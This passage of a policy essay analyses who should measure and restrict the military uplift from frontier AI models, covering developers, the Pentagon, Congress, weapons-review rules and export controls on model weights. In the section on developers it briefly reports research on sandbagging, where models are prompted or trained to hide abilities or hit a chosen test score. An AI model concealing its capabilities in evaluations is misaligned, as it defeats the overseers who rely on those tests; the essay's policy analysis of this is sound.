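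*Anthropic and Alignment*, an essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, adds a harsher argument. If AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, a company that decides how the state may use it is building a rival centre of power, and no government will tolerate that. This may be a good prediction, but it doesn't show whether the government would measure uplift accurately or set a sensible limit.

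The weak point in the accountability premise is that the people who now decide are not the ones voters can most easily hold to account. Lawfare reported that the Pentagon's Emil Michael objected to companies adding policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Yet Rozenshtein finds that Congress has imposed some reporting requirements but no substantive rules about which AI applications the military may pursue. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reviews new proposals in Congress, which would change this only if they became law. Until then, as Tillipman points out, the executive acts on its own interpretation of what is "lawful", and a supplier who disagrees can usually seek a remedy only afterwards.

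Secrecy further weakens elected control because voters cannot object to uplift figures they never see. Legislators can learn more, as Senator Warner did when the NSA's director told him about Mythos, but the director chose what to tell him.

*Clawed*, an essay in Hyperdimensional by the former Trump White House adviser Dean Ball, warns against equating "democratic" control with governmental control.

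The accountability premise supports giving the judgement to Congress more than it supports giving it to the Pentagon. Rozenshtein wants legislation, and Stratechery calls for new laws and stronger oversight of surveillance.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) also questions whether a single state body should oversee frontier AI, arguing that it would know less than the companies, tend to defer to them, and attract lobbying from every industry that AI threatens. He proposes that government license competing private bodies to certify developers, who would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. His concern about deference applies to assessing military uplift too. Protection from lawsuits would be a weak incentive there, though, because an army that plans better with a model seldom gives anyone grounds to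 sue the developer.

### The argument for developers

The argument for developers has four premises:

- They see a model before anyone else.
- They know best how to draw out its abilities.
- They can still withhold it.
- They answer for what they release.

Developers see their models first, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that private firms make many of the most consequential decisions about frontier AI, including what safeguards to use and when to release models. But seeing a model first also gives developers a chance to conceal what it can do. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research in which people prompted or trained models to hide particular abilities or reach a chosen test score, known as sandbagging. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions how a government could prevent sandbagging and whether companies would report evidence that their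 systems were dangerous. Developers also lose their advantage after delivery, because many military uses emerge on classified networks they cannot observe.

The developers' strongest premise is that they are best placed to draw out a model's abilities. Thurnherr and colleagues credit companies with high expertise and low costs, but add that prompting can reveal behaviour the developer did not expect. States can also hire skilled testers. The UK AI Security Institute says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023.

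Military tasks also call for the expertise of a staff officer, who knows what to ask for and can tell when a plan is wrong. In the supply example, the developer's engineers are good at prompting but have no officers to help them, while the army has officers but lacks skill at prompting. Suppose the army also has a classified planning tool, unknown to the developer, that cuts the work per usable plan from 80 hours to 50.

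| Who measures (invented figures) | Hours without the model | Hours with the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 80 | 40 | 2.0 times |
| Army alone | 50 | 45 | 1.1 times |
| Both together | 50 | 30 | 1.7 times |

The joint figure is the most accurate because it compares the best result anyone achieved with the model to the best anyone achieved without it. If the limit were 1.5 times, the army, judging alone, would wrongly clear the model. The developer, judging alone, would reach the right verdict, but only because it overestimated the old workload by enough to outweigh its weaker results with the model.

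Being able to withhold a model gives a developer power, but not necessarily good judgement. Competition between companies also limits that power. Rozenshtein argues that Anthropic's refusal cannot constrain the government because it will get unrestricted AI from someone else. According to Tillipman, Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want".

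Suppose five developers each have an 80% chance of refusing to supply a dangerous capability, and decide independently. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the buyer finds a willing seller about two times in three. Real developers watch each other, which could make refusals more or less common. Either way, the most permissive company effectively sets the limit on what the buyer can get. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes federal purchasing rules, still in development, that would require vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use.

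Developers answer in part to their employees and customers. Tillipman reports that OpenAI changed the surveillance terms of its February agreement after hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position and users organised a boycott. But employees and customers do not represent the public, and they can react only to terms they have heard about. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* points out that Anthropic's published constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, does not govern the models the company supplies to the Pentagon. The public therefore cannot hold Anthropic to that document where military uplift is greatest.

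Developers have no public mandate, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that private companies may undervalue national interests. Wiblin, who writes and broadcasts about AI, still partly defends resistance, arguing that people may weigh how a decision is made against what the process would produce, and need not support every outcome of a legitimate process. That justifies a company in declining work it thinks harmful, but gives it less justification for setting rules that everyone else must follow.

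*Clawed* suggests a possible limit to a developer's authority by comparing it to a fighter jet manufacturer's. The manufacturer can properly certify a jet only up to a certain altitude, but it probably should not forbid the air force to fly higher. Similarly, a developer has good standing to report that its model cuts planning time by 40%, but less standing to decide that an army may not plan that quickly. Ball admits that this line is hard to write into law.

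### Three cases

Who should judge military uplift also depends on who would gain from the finding. The table shows which finding would suit each party, though the people involved may resist these incentives.

| Who gains | Who knows the baseline | Finding that suits the developer | Finding that suits the developer's own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own state | Its armed forces | Large enough to sell, too small to bring restrictions | Large and acceptable |
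| A rival state | The rival, and intelligence agencies in part | Small, if the developer wants to sell abroad or publish the weights | Large, if the state wants to restrict the rival |
| An armed group | Largely public, so testers can recreate it | Small, because a large gain means costly safeguards | Accurate, unless the state supports the group |

#### The developer's own state

If a model lets ten analysts track as many people as a thousand could before, the agency that employs them can measure this gain well with the developer's help. But neither has much reason to call it excessive, since the agency wants the ability and the developer wants the contract. The people under surveillance have the most to lose and take no part in the assessment.

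Rozenshtein's proposal fits this case best. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the Pentagon must report. A company could still decline the work and lose the business, so neither side could compel the other.

He also applies his view to a future administration that his readers might prefer. If xAI refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement, he argues, a president should be able to drop its technology. The example shows that people who like Anthropic's limits might dislike the principle that a supplier's views should bind the state.

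#### A rival state

A developer is a poor judge of whether military uplift to a rival country is acceptable. It may know how well its model writes attack code, but it has little information about what the rival's forces can already do, and it may hope to sell to customers there. The state has intelligence on the rival, and its agencies have good reason to take a large gain in the rival's capabilities seriously.

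States may take military uplift too seriously. An agency that misses a dangerous gain will face more blame than one that raises a false alarm, and restricting a foreign competitor may please domestic industry. If a state asks its allies to adopt the same restrictions, they could reasonably suspect either motive.

Measuring the gain also leaves out how the rival will respond. Stratechery argues that cutting China off from advanced chips gives it less to lose by destroying the Taiwanese factories that make them. The same reasoning could apply to restrictions on models. A restriction that prevents a twofold gain in planning may be a mistake if it makes war more likely, and neither a developer's tests nor an army's can show whether it would.

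Some writers therefore want a judge above any single state. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. The new agency would harmonise and monitor national rules on frontier AI, and only states that complied could import the most advanced chips. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together with companies. He thinks this could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects run by one state or by the technology companies.

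An allied project would include governments that do not share all of the Pentagon's interests. But all its members would benefit from a gain to their own side, and a rival would be unlikely to see them as neutral. The nuclear agency is also an imperfect model, because it does not judge how much the nuclear powers' arsenals add to their strength. Belfield accepts that such institutions may take years or decades to build.

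Rivals could take the more modest step of exchanging information. Two states could, for example, tell each other what kinds of military task they test for without disclosing results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* discusses confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce danger through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits. It suggests that it may be too early for AI arms control, partly because the technology changes faster than negotiators can work.

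#### An armed group

The interests of developers and states align best when the test measures uplift to armed groups, since developers don't want these groups to gain anything and states usually don't either. The baseline is also easiest to recreate in this case, using novices with internet access, as in the laboratory trial with 153 people. Developers are biased towards a low estimate of uplift, but a second team can correct this by repeating the test.

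Thurnherr and colleagues work through such examples, asking first who is capable of developing each test and then who is suitable. They recommend that government bodies work in-house on tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because this work needs deep access to the model and possibly classified information. They recommend funding several outside teams to develop tests of whether a model helps people use unclassified information, and perhaps also requiring companies to develop tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for tests of cyber misuse when testers need only ordinary access to the model.

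Their criteria include urgency, since the fastest capable team may be the best choice if harm is near. Even then, deciding whether to accept the risk is a separate matter. A regulator has to decide how much extra danger the public should bear for the benefits of releasing a model, and a developer with a product to sell is poorly placed to make that decision instead.

Governments also arm groups that fight on their side. A state that wanted such a group to plan better attacks would have the same incentives as it has with its own forces, so its testers would lose the neutrality that otherwise makes uplift to armed groups easier to judge.

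### If neither qualifies alone

Joint measurement requires each side to expose something it wants to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this the mutual privacy problem. The developer fears that testers will leak its model, and the testers fear that the developer will learn what they are looking for if it sees their questions. In a military test, the questions might also reveal how an army plans to fight.

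Technical measures could help keep both sides' information private during testing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* explores solutions based on cryptography and special hardware. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests running sensitive tests on government computers in secure facilities, or guaranteeing that testers' data will be deleted. It also raises the question of how to prove that the deployed model is the one that was tested, which matters for models that developers adapt for government.

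Requiring both the developer and the state to approve a model works only where their interests differ. If a rival state stands to gain from the model, a developer that wants sales and a state that fears the rival may catch each other's errors. If the developer's own state stands to gain, both tend to err towards approval, so requiring both adds little. An independent reviewer would be most useful in that second case.

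Someone also has to choose the limit before the testers report, or the result will influence the choice. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that acceptable levels of harm to human life need democratic deliberation, and complains that technologists have set these levels without it. A limit is easier to debate in public than a measurement. A legislature could announce, for example, that no agency may use AI to track more than a set number of Americans without warrants, while keeping the results of particular tests secret. Voters could argue about the number, though they would have to trust whoever told them that the agencies had not exceeded it.

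## Who can act on a finding of military uplift?

Several bodies can act on a finding of military uplift, but most would restrict a model only if it strengthened someone else's forces. When a model strengthens a country's own military, the government usually buys it and sometimes reviews the weapon that will contain it. No American authority appears to be responsible for restricting a general-purpose model because it makes American forces too capable.

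### Six actors and their powers

The table assumes the home state is the United States. A trigger is whatever would prompt the actor to use its power, and an incentive is how the actor would probably be inclined to act once it had the finding.

| Actor and powers | Home military gains | Foreign military gains | Non-state group gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer:** withhold the model, filter requests, limit access | Trigger: its own red lines. Incentive: keep the customer and avoid retaliation | Trigger: a safety threshold or a government order. Incentive: foreign sales, against trouble at home | Trigger: a chemical, biological or cyber threshold. Incentive: avoid blame for an attack, at the lowest cost |
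| **Buying department:** buy, refuse, end a contract, exclude a supplier, review a weapon | Trigger: a military need. Incentive: get the gain quickly | Trigger: intelligence about the rival. Incentive: match the gain and press for restrictions | Trigger: a warning from testers or intelligence. Incentive: deny the gain, unless the group is an ally |
| **Legislature:** pass laws, set budgets, hold hearings | Trigger: the yearly defence bill, a leak or a failed operation. Incentive: strong forces, against distrust of the executive | Trigger: the yearly defence bill. Incentive: restrict the rival, against industry lobbying | Trigger: an attack or a near miss. Incentive: be seen to prevent the next one |
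| **Courts:** block or annul unlawful acts | Trigger: a lawsuit. Incentive: little stake in the gain, but a habit of deferring on national security | Trigger: a company's challenge to a restriction. Incentive: the same | Trigger: a prosecution or a claim for damages. Incentive: the same |
| **Export authority:** require or refuse a licence | Trigger: normally none, because a sale to the home military is not an export | Trigger: a finding that the model would help a rival. Incentive: restrict, against lost sales | Trigger: a risk that a group abroad gets the model. Incentive: restrict |
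| **Allied governments:** buy or refuse, copy restrictions, negotiate common rules | Trigger: an offer to share the model, or a joint operation. Incentive: share the gain | Trigger: a request from Washington or their own intelligence. Incentive: join in, unless their companies lose business | Trigger: a shared warning. Incentive: cooperate |

Courts are probably the weakest of these checks. They can act only when someone sues, and people whom an agency watches in secret seldom have the evidence to do so. The two Anthropic rulings were about how the government may treat a supplier, and neither court had to decide how capable an army should become.

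### When the home military gains

The Pentagon's recent decisions fit the first column of the table. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He argued that cheap computing, "superintelligence" and commercial manufacturing had made low-cost precision strikes widespread, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The new command is meant to acquire more of this military capability.

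The command is planned for 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it without a new law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the special purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. Congress could therefore attach conditions, such as a report on what the new systems add to military capability.

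So far Congress has argued more about the money. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration asked for $102.5 billion for next-generation technology and autonomous systems, including $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. The request was part of a $350 billion package outside the normal defence budget, and the House's budget plan would allow about $60 billion, or 17%, of that package. If that figure holds, it will considerably restrict the military's use of AI, but for reasons of cost.

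The Pentagon can also loosen its own rules on using AI. In April it approved, without announcing it, a revised targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. So a finding that a rival had gained military uplift would strengthen the case for the United States to seek a matching gain.

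The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That assurance is stronger than the written rule. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the rule's 2023 revision, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy.

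Anthropic's limit on surveillance is the best counterexample, because the company restricted its own government's use of a model partly because the model was too capable. But the government responded by excluding the company. NSPM-11, the June memorandum, requires agencies to drop other suppliers for limiting use. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) notes that agencies may do so "for default", which treats the supplier as having broken the contract. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, the memorandum places accountability for AI use in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

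A developer can therefore still restrict a model for domestic use, though doing so has consequences. The Pentagon also restricts models, but it excluded Claude because it feared the model would do too little.

### Directive 3000.09

The closest American check on a military AI system is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary can waive these approvals in cases of urgent military need.

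The officials check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement, that the weapon stays within the time and area the commanders intended, and that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a legal review and evidence of realistic testing.

These rules treat a general-purpose model differently in each job it does:

| Use of the model | Treatment under the directive |
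|---|---|
| A drone that chooses and attacks targets after launch | Senior officials review it twice |
| A ship's defences, which shoot down a mass missile attack while an operator can intervene | Covered, but exempt from senior review |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer, who selects which to attack | At most a semi-autonomous weapon, so exempt from senior review |
| Software that breaks into an enemy's network | Not covered |
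| A planner for a brigade's supply move | Not covered, because it is not a weapon |

Reviewing systems rather than models makes sense because a test of the model alone could not show whether a drone will mistake a bus for a troop carrier. That depends on the drone's camera, its radio link, its crew's training and where it flies, as well as on the model. The directive also requires a new review when a weapon's algorithms change so much that the old approval no longer covers them, so replacing the model inside a drone could call for one.

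But the review is designed to catch failures. The directive defines failure as a loss of intended function, and calls for unintended attacks to be reduced to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A weapon that let the same crew destroy three times as many correctly chosen targets would not count as a failure, and the officials could regard the large uplift as a reason to approve it.

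Classification also depends on how the military chooses to use a system. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission on its own but has been used with an operator making the final decision to attack. A change in that procedure could make it an autonomous weapon instead of a semi-autonomous one, even if the machine stayed the same. Just Security adds that AI agents that gather data and propose courses of action do not clearly fit the Pentagon's categories, although AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after firing in the war with Iran.

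The directive covers autonomous weapons but excludes cyber attack. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have thresholds for cyber attack but none for autonomous weapons. Neither the directive nor developers' own tests cover supply planning.

The June memorandum also ordered yearly reviews of the directive, though the first update was apparently still overdue in December. Under the directive's current version, foreign sales of autonomous weapons go through the Pentagon's existing procedures for technology transfers. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the United States would lose exclusive control of weapons once they left the country.

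### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies to states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires similar legal reviews when the Pentagon buys or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

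The word "method" could cover more than weapons. An army that lets a model draw up its target lists has arguably adopted a new method of warfare, even if its weapons have not changed. Lawyers would then have to examine the whole arrangement, including how long an officer has to check each name on the list.

Article 36 reviewers would still be examining a use of the model, not the model itself. A lawyer can judge a known use against the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use to judge. Article 36 also concerns legality, so reviewers would have no reason to reject a model because it triples the number of lawful strikes an army can carry out. The state conducts the review itself and need not publish the result.

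A treaty could limit autonomous weapons directly, but governments have not agreed on one. In November 2026 the 128 countries in the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, a newsletter based on press reports. They avoided the word "negotiate", and the result may not be binding. The United States had proposed five more years of talks on a non-binding text. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the convention works by consensus, so a few large arms producers could block them. Press accounts disagree about whether France and Germany resisted, so America's allies may not act together.

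### Trusted access

A developer that finds a dangerous cyber capability in a model usually blocks the riskiest requests in the public version and gives fuller access to customers it has vetted, an arrangement known as trusted access. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra after giving it a Critical cyber rating. Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws, so defenders who get the model early have a chance to repair their systems first.

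How much a head start helps defenders depends on what they do with it. In another invented case, attackers with the full model could find 1,000 serious flaws in common software. Defenders who get the model first find 600 of them, and the software's makers fix 480. A typical organisation installs 70% of those fixes, or 336. When the attackers obtain an equivalent model, they can still use 664 flaws against that organisation, about a third fewer than without the head start.

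Vetted defenders can include armed forces. OpenAI supplies NATO through Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. A July statement by the company also lists cyber-defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These are defensive arrangements, and there is no public evidence that any partner has used them to attack. But, as with the NSA's hypothetical router, knowledge gained for defence can also be used to attack. Once vetting has established who the customer is, the developer relies on contract terms, filters and records of use.

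Trusted access is still a reasonable response to criminals and armed groups. A full public release would help them immediately, whereas withholding the model from everyone would leave flaws unrepaired. Excluding armed forces would weaken the defence of networks that hostile states already attack. But trusted access does not limit the home military's gains, and it may increase that military's advantage because its rivals do not have the capability yet.

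### The 2027 defence bill

Congress has the clearest power to fill this gap, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. The most likely vehicle for such legislation is the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets military policy. The House passed its version for fiscal 2027 by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a separate version, but an attempt to bring it to the Senate floor failed.

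According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft would turn much of Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, into law and make it more specific. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system and stop it, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its operational testing office would check the systems, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

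Most of this concerns weapons that go wrong. The draft also directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its record of incidents would not include a system that worked far better than expected. The records of target selection could still help an assessor, because they might show how many targets a staff handled before and after receiving a model.

One clause would forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, however reliable the AI became. Legislators can therefore set a limit that doesn't depend on a weapon failing a test. The committee did not adopt a separate proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills.

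The Senate draft would also create a robotics and autonomous systems command much like Hegseth's. House and Senate negotiators had not resolved that difference by mid-November.

*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds the House draft friendlier to industry on contracts in general. Section 803 would limit which standard contract clauses apply to commercial products, and an off-the-shelf language model might qualify as one. The change would presumably have little effect on the 2025 prototype agreements, which already fall outside the standard purchasing rules. The Senate draft adds more reporting requirements and would restrict officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. Congress could use the same kind of travel restriction to obtain uplift assessments.

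The bill treats a rival's gains differently. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders agreed to attach three measures restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. One would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. Industry can still weaken Congress's incentive to impose such limits, and in 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign to remove a similar measure.

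By early December 2026 negotiators had not released a final text but expected to within days. Congress has passed the bill every year for half a century. If it did not pass this one by 3 January 2027, both drafts would expire and the new Democratic majorities would start again. Jack Reed, whose bill with Senator Chris Coons supplied most of the Senate's language on autonomous weapons, is in line to chair the Senate committee. Adam Smith, his likely counterpart in the House, has promised more public testimony from Pentagon officials and a review of contracts with private companies. The committees could obtain uplift figures through such hearings without a new law, though members might have to hear them in closed session.

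## Can export controls on model weights act on such findings?

Export controls could act on a finding that a model would strengthen a foreign army, but the United States has no standing rule designed for this. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a control on model weights. It dropped the plan four months later, before any company had to comply, and deleted the control from its regulations in November 2026. The control was based on how much computing a developer had used to train a model, so it would not have taken military uplift into account.

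### Classification, destination, licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers US export controls on items with both civilian and military uses. Its rules cover American items anywhere in the world and some foreign items made with American technology.

Suppose a Californian developer wants to put a copy of its model on a server in Singapore. It first has to find the code that BIS gives to that kind of item. BIS created 4E091 for model weights, where the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The developer then checks whether items under that code need a licence for Singapore. BIS sorts countries into groups, such as Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. If Singapore needs a licence, the developer looks for an exception and applies for a licence if none fits. BIS decides some applications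 case by case and begins others with a presumption that it will approve or refuse.

Whether an export needs a licence can depend as much on the buyer as on the item's classification code. An exporter needs a licence for any item the rules cover, however ordinary, if it knows the item is going to a military-intelligence service in China or Russia. This applies to model weights whether or not they have their own code.

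Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's country. If BIS controls a model's weights and makes no exemption for such releases, a developer in San Francisco needs the same licence to let a Chinese engineer copy them as to send them to Beijing. The rule does not apply to permanent US residents.

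### The January 2025 rule

BIS announced the control on model weights in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. The control was part of a larger rule on advanced chips, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. In the Federal Register, BIS wrote that the new code covered "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, this would have been the first export control on model weights.

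The code applied to closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Ten thousand NVIDIA H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take nearly ten months to perform that many. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, BIS chose this measure because it considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. BIS did not think any existing model met the definition but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

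A company exporting such weights would have needed a licence for every destination. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* lists 18 destinations, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, for which BIS would have presumed approval. It would have presumed refusal for all others. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an exception that let companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries export weights without a licence to anywhere not under an arms embargo. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, so a developer could not avoid it simply by training its model in another country.

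BIS left out open weights, in keeping with a general principle that its rules do not cover published technology. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one. If somebody published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence. This is sensible, since there is little point in controlling a model weaker than one anyone can download. But a foreign company could have loosened American controls by publishing one very large model, even if it performed poorly. Conversely, an efficient open model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would not have moved the limit even if it outperformed every closed model above 10^26.

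Another exemption covered closed models that a developer built by further training a published model. Law firms' summaries differ on how much extra training it allowed. WilmerHale gives 10^25 operations or 10% of the training total, whichever is higher, while the National Law Review gives 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25%. Under either limit, a contractor could have taken an open model, spent 10^25 operations training it on an army's doctrine, kept the result secret and exported it without a licence under 4E091. The extra training might add little to the model's general ability but make it much more useful for planning a supply move.

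The rule never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. It argued in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. According to Steptoe, the administration also claimed that the rule would have damaged diplomatic relations. Companies were then unsure which parts of the rule were still valid, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026, when BIS removed 4E091 and the provision on weights produced abroad, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports.

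### Counting operations or testing for uplift

Training compute has advantages as a trigger for export controls. A developer can plan for it before training starts, and an official can check the reported total against records of how many chips ran and for how long. Neither needs classified information. But the total does not show what the developer trained the model to do.

In an invented case, two American developers want to sell their model weights to a foreign defence ministry. Both models undergo the test from the supply-planning example, in which trained army staff need 80 hours per usable plan with their old software. One model is fairly small, but its developer trained it heavily on military exercises, while the other is larger and its developer concentrated on video. The test-based rule requires an export licence if a model makes the staff at least twice as productive.

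| Invented model | Training operations | Hours per usable plan | Gain | Under the 2025 rule | Under the test-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small military planner | 9 × 10^25 | 30 | 2.7 times | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| Large video model | 3 × 10^26 | 64 | 1.25 times | Licence needed | No licence needed |

The 2025 rule would have made the wrong model wait for a licence if the aim was to limit military gains. (The video model might still deserve a licence for another reason, such as skill at cyber attack, which this test doesn't measure.)

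The test-based result is only as reliable as its baseline, however. If the foreign ministry already has an open model that cuts its staff's time to 40 hours, the small planner's uplift is 40 ÷ 30, or 1.3 times, which is below the limit. The result changes at a baseline of 60 hours, so officials would need to know whether the foreign staff take more or less time than that, and intelligence agencies might not be able to tell them.

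Export controls suit findings about uplift in one respect, because uplift depends on who receives the model and licences already differ by destination and user. Testers could measure a model's performance with trained staff once, and officials could compare the result with a separate baseline for each country. The 2025 rule made a similar distinction with its list of 18 places, though trust in a government is separate from how much its army would gain.

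A test-based rule would require somebody to test every candidate model, with its refusals removed, before its first export and again after any substantial update. The tests would also need large samples. In the example, the staff spend 24 hours on each attempt with the small planner, and umpires accept 80% of the plans. If the testers score only 50 plans, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. The gain would then be between 2.3 and 3.0 times, even if the testers knew the old figure of 80 hours exactly. That is enough to show that the model exceeds a limit of 2, but not whether it exceeds a limit of 2.5. A seller hoping to avoid the licence would also have a reason to get poor results from its own model, so the government could not rely on the seller's test.

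Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a company cannot classify its own model by a test it isn't allowed to see. Exporters normally classify their own products, and under the 2025 rule they could do so with BIS guidance or with technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISSI) and the Energy Department, according to the National Law Review. They could also ask BIS to classify a model for them. If BIS published the tasks and the limit, foreign armies would learn which gains worried American planners, and developers could train their models to fail the tasks.

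A workable compromise might use compute to decide which models the government tests, and a classified test to decide which ones need a licence. The compute threshold would have to be well below 10^26 operations, or the government would never test the small planner. Testing would also need to cover models that a developer had adapted with military data, since that training can matter a great deal while adding few operations.

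BIS can act on the result by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a named item now needs a licence. Because this does not require publishing a general rule, officials could act on a classified finding about a single model. The June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models gives some idea of how such a restriction works in practice.

Developers would have limited means of contesting a finding. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind these rules, exempts most BIS decisions from the usual court review of agency decisions. A company can appeal within the Commerce Department, but CAISI, the most likely tester outside the cyber field, belongs to the same department. An appeal would be more useful if the company's security-cleared staff could see the test and a second team could repeat it. Otherwise, a developer that believed the testers had used the wrong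 baseline would have no way to show it.

### Weights that are already public

Export controls cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a tool for military questions. They needed no export licence and no help from Meta. Meta's terms prohibited military use at the time, and the company called the work unauthorised. The researchers' paper described an experiment, which is evidence that the Chinese military was interested but not that any unit relied on the tool.

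How long a control on closed weights can delay a foreign army depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. If that holds for military tasks, refusing a licence for the best closed model keeps its abilities from the army for about four months. The army might lose even less in practice, because it could build its planning software around an existing open model and switch to a better one when it appeared.

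General lag figures may understate how long open models take to match specialised skills. Few developers of open models have a reason to train them on an army's classified doctrine, so an open equivalent of a model like Claude Gov is unlikely to appear as quickly. Controls on weights would therefore protect such government versions the longest, though their developers and customers already guard them closely.

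BIS could require a licence before a developer publishes any weights. This requirement would probably face a free-speech challenge in the United States, and it would bind only developers subject to American law. If Chinese companies kept publishing strong models, foreign armies would switch to them. American developers would then lose users, and the requirement would prevent little of the uplift.

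### Theft and access over the internet

Export rules rely on identifying and punishing violators, which a foreign intelligence service can usually avoid. They can still make theft somewhat harder, because each copy of the weights in a foreign data centre is another target and refusing some licences reduces the number of copies abroad. The 2025 rule also included security conditions. None of these measures protects the copies at home, where a developer keeps its newest models.

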